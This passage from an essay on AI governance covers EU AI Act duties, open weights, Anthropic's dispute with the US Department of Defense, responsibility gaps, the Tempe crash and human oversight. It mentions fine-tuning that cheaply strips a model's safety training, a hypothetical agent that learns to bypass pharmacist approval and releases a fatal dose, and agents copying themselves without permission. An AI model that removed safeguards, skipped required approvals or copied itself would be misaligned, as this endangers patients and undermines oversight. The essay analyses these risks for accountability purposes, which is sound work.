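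Anyone who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on their own data, may take on these duties for the part they changed. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, though this test is only indicative. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than a hospital would use to fine-tune the model on its own notes. In June 2026, Teichmann still considered the boundary unclear and in need of further guidance, perhaps based on how far the modification alters the model's behaviour or whether it serves a high-risk use.

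His criteria suit red lines better than a measure of computation does. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Someone who did this to a more capable model could make it dangerous while using far less computation than the one-third test requires.

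The EU AI Act places duties on companies, so it mostly leaves open who inside them has to act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, covers this in the eighth commitment of its safety and security chapter. Signatories define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements are adequate. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks, while the heads of research and product manage them, a chief risk officer monitors and an internal auditor checks. Signatories also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

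The Code is voluntary. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign it, but its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it would not cover the hospital's software firm. The firm could still have used the idea. Its release manager was responsible for meeting the delivery date and also decided whether the fault was serious enough to miss it.

### Which duties apply now

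Many of these duties are not yet in force. The "Omnibus", a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Duties | Who has them | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | Providers and deployers | In force since 2 February 2025 |
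| New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | Apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 16 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
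| Articles 16 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's agent would probably fall into the last row if regulators treat it as a medical device. The model company now has binding duties under the Act, but most of the duties for the firm and the hospital have not yet taken effect. Medical device law and data protection law already apply to both.

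### Where the law reaches only the deployer

By contrast, in most of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, any duties imposed by rules on general-purpose AI fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, online platforms and firms that a regulator already supervises. Only 22% of the provisions in the study are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the study outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. One reason is that four in five of the governing bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI and extended the new rules to the companies they already regulated.

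Proposals for red lines, such as the one in the OECD blog essay, usually begin with the developer. For behaviour lines this is hard to avoid, because a deployer cannot change what a model is able to do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but people can generate the images in any country where the model is available. A regulator there can punish the user afterwards but usually has no power over the developer's choices.

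There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on deployers, because these jurisdictions have to govern models built by companies they cannot license or tax. Anton Leicht, a critic whose work the study discusses, argues that middle powers will not succeed in constraining American developers and that governing deployment is easier.

The EU might spare other countries some of this work if developers apply its rules everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report two views. One is that the safety measures in the Code of Practice change the model itself, and maintaining a different model for each market is expensive, so signatories will sell the safer model worldwide. The other is that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the fuller documentation only in Europe. The first view seems more plausible for mitigations under Article 55 that a developer trains into the model, and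 the second for the paperwork that Article 53 requires. Other countries may therefore get some of the protection without the documents that would let them check it.

### When the weights are public

All of these rules work better if the developer can still intervene after release. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can look for misuse, correct faults, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can do none of this with those copies.

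Suppose the hospital's agent used such a model on the hospital's own machines. If the model company discovered that the model misreads 2 as 20, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but the agent would keep using the old one until somebody at the firm or the hospital replaced it. Whoever runs each copy would be responsible for watching for faults and withdrawing the model. The licence would still set terms of use, but the developer would have no account to close and would often not know who was breaking the terms.

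Teichmann uses the principle of control to explain why the AI Act treats open models more lightly. A developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the documentation that Article 53 requires for authorities and downstream firms. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Teichmann warns that an exemption that is too broad would leave powerful models unregulated, while one that is too narrow could discourage useful open development.

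A developer that publishes a model for download has less control over it, which is a fair reason to reduce its duties for ordinary faults that a careful hospital can catch, but not for red lines about weapons. One group that removes the safeguards can cross those lines however careful other deployers are. The developer chose to give up control, and nobody else can restore it. Its main duty for such lines must therefore come before publication, and should include testing what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned the safeguards away. The same model might be acceptable on the developer's own servers but not as a download.

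Public weights also have advantages for a deployer. The hospital can inspect the model, keep patient records on its own premises, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or switch off. Military customers want some of the same things. Anthropic has not published the weights of its model, Claude, but it had no more access to the copies on the US military's classified networks than it would have had to a downloaded model.

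### Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even in Europe much of the division of duties for them would depend on contracts. In the United States, Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) have spent much of 2026 in court after failing to agree on a contract.

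*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

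In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Department use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

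Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations in court on 9 March.

### Whether Anthropic could intervene in a running system

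In its written justification, the Department claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified in writing that this was impossible because, once Claude was running on the Department's systems, the company could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. Claude could not change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers tested before approving it. The government version contained a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

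Ramasamy works for one of the parties, but the Department, which runs the systems he described, did not contradict him. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and also wrote the Department's risk assessment, declared on 17 March that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The Department later told the court that real-time access was not its true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

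Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its exclusions. These were promises by the customer, and the company might never have found out if the Department had broken them. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a "veto" is hard to reconcile with this, unless Claude's own refusals counted as one. Such refusals had happened at least once, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

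### The court rulings

Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stopped agencies from enforcing the president's directive but left the Department free to choose a different supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute in her case, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", covers covert acts and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent the day after the designation, telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

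Anthropic challenged the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the risk of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

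The two courts were interpreting different statutory language. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. By then the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after deployment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority considered it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.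 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The California court found that the two exclusions that started this dispute were purely contractual, but the majority's reading could affect limits on model behaviour well beyond this dispute. A developer that wants its model never to do something has to train the refusal into the model or build it into the surrounding software. Under this ruling, a developer that does so openly and in good faith can still become a supply chain risk if the Department considers the task lawful and necessary.

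For now, the Department may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Department work, but other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since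 2018.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Department's argument rests mainly on who has the authority to decide. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that limit the military, and courts can enforce them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgement for that of officials who, unlike the supplier, must answer to Congress. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

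Another practical objection is that many terms used in red lines, including "mass surveillance", have unclear boundaries, and a commander cannot stop during an operation to ask a company what it meant. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions somewhat weakened the company's case, because someone at the supplier would have had to grant them.

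The Department also argued that it has to trust its suppliers because it cannot fully inspect what they deliver. At a July hearing, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). Two of the appeals judges had raised similar concerns in May. The difficulty is real, but it applies equally to every supplier's models, as the government conceded in California. It is a better reason to test all suppliers' models more thoroughly than to exclude the one company that stated its restrictions openly.

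### The case for a developer's right to refuse

Amodei told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. This argument applies the principle of foreseeability, under which a developer shares the blame for what follows if it sells a model for a job that it knows from testing the model cannot do safely. The AI Act relies on similar reasoning when it obliges civilian deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

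His reason on surveillance was different. Anthropic believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. A clause permitting all lawful uses would permit such uses too.

Anthropic also denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei said publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned Claude's use in an operation, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei confirmed that it had no objection. Losing a supplier constrains a customer much less than a veto would if the customer can buy elsewhere.

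The argument from reliability is strong but may be temporary. It would no longer support the exclusion if later tests showed that Claude could do the job safely, so it justifies something closer to a capability threshold than a red line. The argument about surveillance would hold however much the model improved, because a better model makes surveillance easier. It depends, though, on a judgement about how far the state may watch its citizens, and the Department's objection to decisions by unelected executives is strongest there. But that objection implies only that a company should not direct how the military fights, not that the company has to sell. Judge Lin, who ruled against the government, agreed that the Department could have bought from someone else.

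### The terms other developers accepted

The Department had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, as Huamani reports. OpenAI states in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes. The company describes limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published ties them largely to existing law and Department policy, so the limits might loosen if either became more permissive.

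OpenAI also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud and run its own safety systems around them. If that works as described, OpenAI has a technical control that Anthropic lacked on classified networks, but weaker contractual limits. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was not neutral, since his company had just lost the government's business. Outsiders cannot check how the safety systems perform on classified work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

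If other developers accept the Department's clause, one company's refusal has little effect on the government, so the refusal is weak both as a veto and as a safeguard. If every leading developer refused, the government would have much more difficulty pursuing the excluded uses, but the complaint about unelected executives would also be much harder to answer.

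## Whether harm can occur for which no one is responsible

An AI system may cross a red line even when a law or contract assigns every duty and everyone carries theirs out. In the hospital example, the release manager was clearly to blame. Suppose instead that the agent learns for itself which orders need a pharmacist. Over several months it records that pharmacists approve a certain morphine product within seconds, so it stops sending them those orders, and one night it releases a fatal dose. Nobody decided to exempt that product from pharmacist review. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for the death, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, though they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

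### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), introduced the term. His argument has four premises:

1. Responsibility for a harm requires control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose a different course.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.
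3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. In a neural network nobody can read those rules directly, and testers can only try inputs and watch what comes out. Learning by trial and error also requires mistakes, so the designer has to permit some.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information that they lack. Sometimes a customer uses the machine precisely because no human expert is available.

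Matthias argues that for some harms, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to deserve blame. He gives the example of an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will reduce average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

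The third premise fits some current systems better than others. Many language models, including the copies of Claude on military networks, do not change after release, so the deployer runs the version that the testers examined. But these models are still opaque, and an agent can meet situations that no tester anticipated. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does.

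Complete control is too high a standard for responsibility, because nobody has it over a car or an employee either. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely act without full knowledge or control. If that were enough to remove responsibility, holding each other responsible would make no sense. Matthias's argument therefore depends on how much control a person needs, which he does not specify.

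### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) about weapons that choose their own targets. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers had warned the military that it might make choices they could not predict. The commander sent it into battle but did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons would be unethical. His argument leads to a red line, whereas Matthias expected society to keep its learning machines despite the responsibility gap.

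Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the commander. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for the conscious decision to use an unpredictable weapon that then kills civilians. Sparrow's position requires that choosing to run a risk does not make a person responsible for the particular result.

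### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow both ask whether anybody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the situation in which nobody does a culpability gap, and distinguish it from three other responsibility gaps, which the table applies to the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone with enough knowledge and control to deserve blame | Nobody chose to drop the morphine product |
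| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the agent suggested a dose |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its conduct to a forum | A public hospital cannot answer an inspector because the firm keeps the test reports |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties, and the ability and motivation to fulfil them | The firm's product team thinks patient safety is the hospital's concern |

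Better procedures could probably help most with public accountability. Outsourcing and trade secrecy cause much of the obscurity in this area. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the contractors who ran welfare systems for some American states and could not, or would not, explain their mistakes. A hospital can insist on access to test reports and change logs before it signs a contract. Procedures can also close much of the active responsibility gap by giving staff clear duties and the training to fulfil them, although they cannot make people care about those duties.

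The model's opacity makes the moral accountability gap harder to close. Techniques for explaining a model's output help less than one might expect, because a few specialists may reach the explanation only long after the event. A doctor who understands the agent's limits can at least explain why she relied on it.

A culpability gap will sometimes remain no matter what procedures are in place, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some of these gaps are tolerable. Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, can compensate the victim but does not show that anyone deserves blame.

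### Knowingly releasing an unpredictable system

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it may answer much of his argument. He also says that statistics do not help assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost optimally does not rule out an error in any one of them. Yet people are often held responsible for risks they know only statistically. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not predict which one he would hit.

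The same reasoning applies to the agent that learned to skip approvals. The software firm could have foreseen that an agent with the power to change the list might drop an opioid, because the red line names exactly that event, even though it could not have foreseen which product would be dropped or when. Anyone who has agreed to a red line has already thought of the kind of harm it covers, so unforeseeability is a much weaker excuse for crossing a red line than for an ordinary accident. The firm also can't excuse itself by arguing that no safeguard is perfect. Amer and colleagues call it a moral failure to use that argument to shed responsibility.

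This reply usually applies more easily to managers than to engineers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame the head of a car company who knowingly put an unpredictable vehicle on public roads, but they consider blaming its developers more controversial, because developers have less power over such decisions.

It also justifies blame only if the risk was unreasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 paper by Simpson and Müller, which compares AI with bridges that occasionally collapse although everyone took proper care. Simpson and Müller accept such harms if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. This works for bridges because engineers, courts and the public have long agreed on what proper care involves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that no such agreement exists for AI, and that a standard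 of technical feasibility would let engineers decide when they are blameless.

It may eventually be unclear whom to hold responsible for harm caused by some agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent that harms someone but has no identifiable owner, perhaps because it kept running after its owner disappeared. Whoever released it could still be held responsible, but they may be impossible to find. An agent that copied itself without permission could cause the same problem, which is another reason to prevent such copying rather than rely on assigning blame afterwards.

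### The denial that there is a gap

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility gaps do not exist. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* as follows. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and it is not fitting to blame the machine either, then nobody ought to be blamed and it is a mistake to demand a culprit, so there is still no gap.

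This view seems consistent with most of what Matthias said, that some harms have no culprit, and seems to differ only on whether that matters. It does matter if blame has purposes other than correctly identifying who is at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list several, including giving people a reason to take care and helping victims get compensation. If the hospital's patient dies and nobody is held responsible, the firm has less reason to be careful with its next product.

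Tigard would let people take measures against designers, programmers or users after a harm, or correct the technology so that it does better in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that correcting a faulty network does not control the risk of developers releasing unsafe products.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, and responsibility for such a choice can be a heavy burden. When two patients need the last intensive-care bed, for instance, a doctor might reasonably prefer to leave the decision to a machine. The argument has some force in such cases but little for red lines, because the people who wrote them have already decided what may never happen and can defend that decision in public.

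Danaher also mentions Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems could bear a kind of responsibility themselves, as companies do. But unlike a company, the hospital's agent has no assets with which to pay a fine.

### Many hands

The learning agent is an unusual case. Most failures are closer to Bovens's problem of many hands, in which often no one's contribution looks serious enough to justify blaming them for the whole failure. Bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before AI, but AI adds more contributors, such as suppliers of models and data, and makes it harder to tell what each one did.

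Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, contrary to the usual complaint that it leaves no one responsible. In his view, a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they at least partly caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. We would not blame the driver, but we would think him callous if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them at least a short explanation.

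Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Neither the engineer nor the owner was careless, but Kiener holds that both must answer for the crash. A smaller contribution may make this duty less pressing but does not remove it.

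This lets a court or an inspectorate start asking questions without first calculating everyone's share of the blame. But the answers may not be informative. Thirty people can each truthfully say they did their best, and the investigators may still not know what to change. Kiener also exempts anyone whose contribution made no difference. If a backup alarm would have failed too, but the main fault caused the accident first, the alarm's designer does not have to answer for the harm. Investigators of a red-line crossing should question that designer anyway, because the alarm may be the last safeguard next time.

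Matthias has come to stress power as well as knowledge. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The Tempe crash and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

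The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger but delayed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to stop the car braking for false alarms. The warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the experimental system was driving.

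Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up only a second before the crash. The Board found that the immediate cause was her failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. Phone records showed that it was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the programme and had been checking work messages.

The Board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. The Board listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as further factors.

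In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

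The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when a larger system fails. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe crash only partly fits, because Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road and so was not a mere scapegoat. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the size of the crew. The hospital's pharmacist would be a clearer case if anyone blamed her for an order that never reached her screen.

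Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the legal process in the Tempe case defined control too narrowly, considering only the person able to intervene at that moment. Uber chose to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona allowed it in order to attract technology companies. They consider both at least prima facie culpable. There was no responsibility gap, since several parties bore some responsibility, but only one of them was prosecuted.

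### How people assign blame

Vasquez's prosecution is consistent with experiments on how people judge such accidents. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who normally controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary driver. The researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, as when the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less.

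Both made errors in Tempe. The researchers warned that the public may underreact to faulty automation, and argued that legislators should therefore set safety standards for such cars instead of leaving them to juries. The experiment does not prove that the same bias explains the Tempe case, because its participants read short descriptions, whereas jurors hear days of evidence and prosecutors decide whom to charge.

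*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) tested a different situation, in which either a human or an AI system decided on bail or advised a judge. In two experiments with 200 participants each, people blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree. They assigned more continuing and future responsibility to the human, but expected both to justify their decisions. An AI system cannot give a justification in the sense that matters here, so some person has to be ready to give one. More recent work by Noh, cited in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), found that laypeople distribute responsibility across networks of people and AI systems. Laypeople may therefore be more willing than the Tempe prosecution was to look beyond the nearest operator.

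### Meaningful human control

If blame tends to fall on the wrong person or on nobody, designers can try to prevent this before an accident. Meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, is meant to do this. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it philosophically in 2018, with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The machine does not have to understand the reasons, because a person in the system can respond to them. The hospital's approval rule exists because opioids can stop a patient's breathing, but the agent responded only to a list of product names. To satisfy tracking, the agent should identify opioids by their ingredients and hold any drug it cannot classify.

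Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also recommend mapping everyone whose plans shape the system. The map would include the firm, which has a delivery date to meet, and the hospital, which wants to save pharmacists' time. Both aims can conflict with the patient's safety. They doubt that a system able to reprogram itself can satisfy tracking. The agent that learned to skip approvals would therefore fail that condition, though it could suggest changes to the list for a pharmacist to approve or reject.

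Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, knows that they may have to answer for it, and is able to fulfil that role. In the overdose case, the release manager would have met these conditions if he had not been under deadline pressure. Nobody at the hospital met them, because nobody there knew that the list had changed. The firm should therefore tell the hospital about any change to the list before it takes effect, and somebody at the hospital should test the new version with sample opioid orders.

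The requirement of at least one person is easy to abuse. A firm could name a junior employee as the person who answers for the agent, deliberately creating a moral crumple zone. The definition excludes this because the employee would lack the necessary ability, but the exclusion works only if somebody outside the firm checks. Tracking also does not settle whose reasons should prevail when they conflict. The red line settles this only for the action it covers, since saving pharmacists' time can never justify releasing an opioid without approval.

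## What the person meant to intervene can do in practice

A pharmacist assigned to watch a hospital's ordering agent may have no real chance of catching a bad order, even if the software firm gives her a stop button. Her chance depends on how well people can do what the law expects of an overseer. Researchers have tested most of these expectations, and people often fall short.

### Article 14 and the conditions for effective oversight

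The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must either build in the necessary measures or tell the deployer which ones to adopt. The provider has to enable the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could comply even if the overseer later missed something.

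The Act does not define effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for it. The overseer needs causal power, meaning they can take an action that would reduce the risk, and epistemic access, meaning they know enough to recognise the risk and choose that action. They also need self-control, the ability to decide on the action and carry it out, which they may lack if they are exhausted or the job is too dull to hold their attention. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. The table matches these conditions to Article 14, using the hospital's agent as the example.

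| What the overseer must be able to do | For the pharmacist | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the model sometimes misreads scanned numbers | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She knows that a dose may look right to her because the agent proposed it | Epistemic access, self-control |
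| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell whether the agent copied a dose from the note or inferred it | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can reject an order | Causal power, self-control |
| Stop the system safely | She can suspend the agent, and the wards still get their medicines | Causal power, self-control |

No row requires fitting intentions, because the law mostly regulates what people do, not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues think the Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply, but penalizing the hospital does not necessarily change what its staff want.

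They also argue that the first three conditions are those of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Participants' judgements in *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, seem to fit this view. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. These results measure how participants felt, not how well they oversaw the drones.

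Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge the four conditions require, because a factory robot may need a stop button while a tool that ranks university applicants may only need an admissions committee that can ignore the ranking. A court applying Article 14 will have to decide how much is enough.

### Resisting the system's advice

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations of a system's output do not reliably help either. In some experiments they increased people's trust in recommendations, even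 wrong ones.

Experiments with language models have found the same problem. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without the model reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used it.

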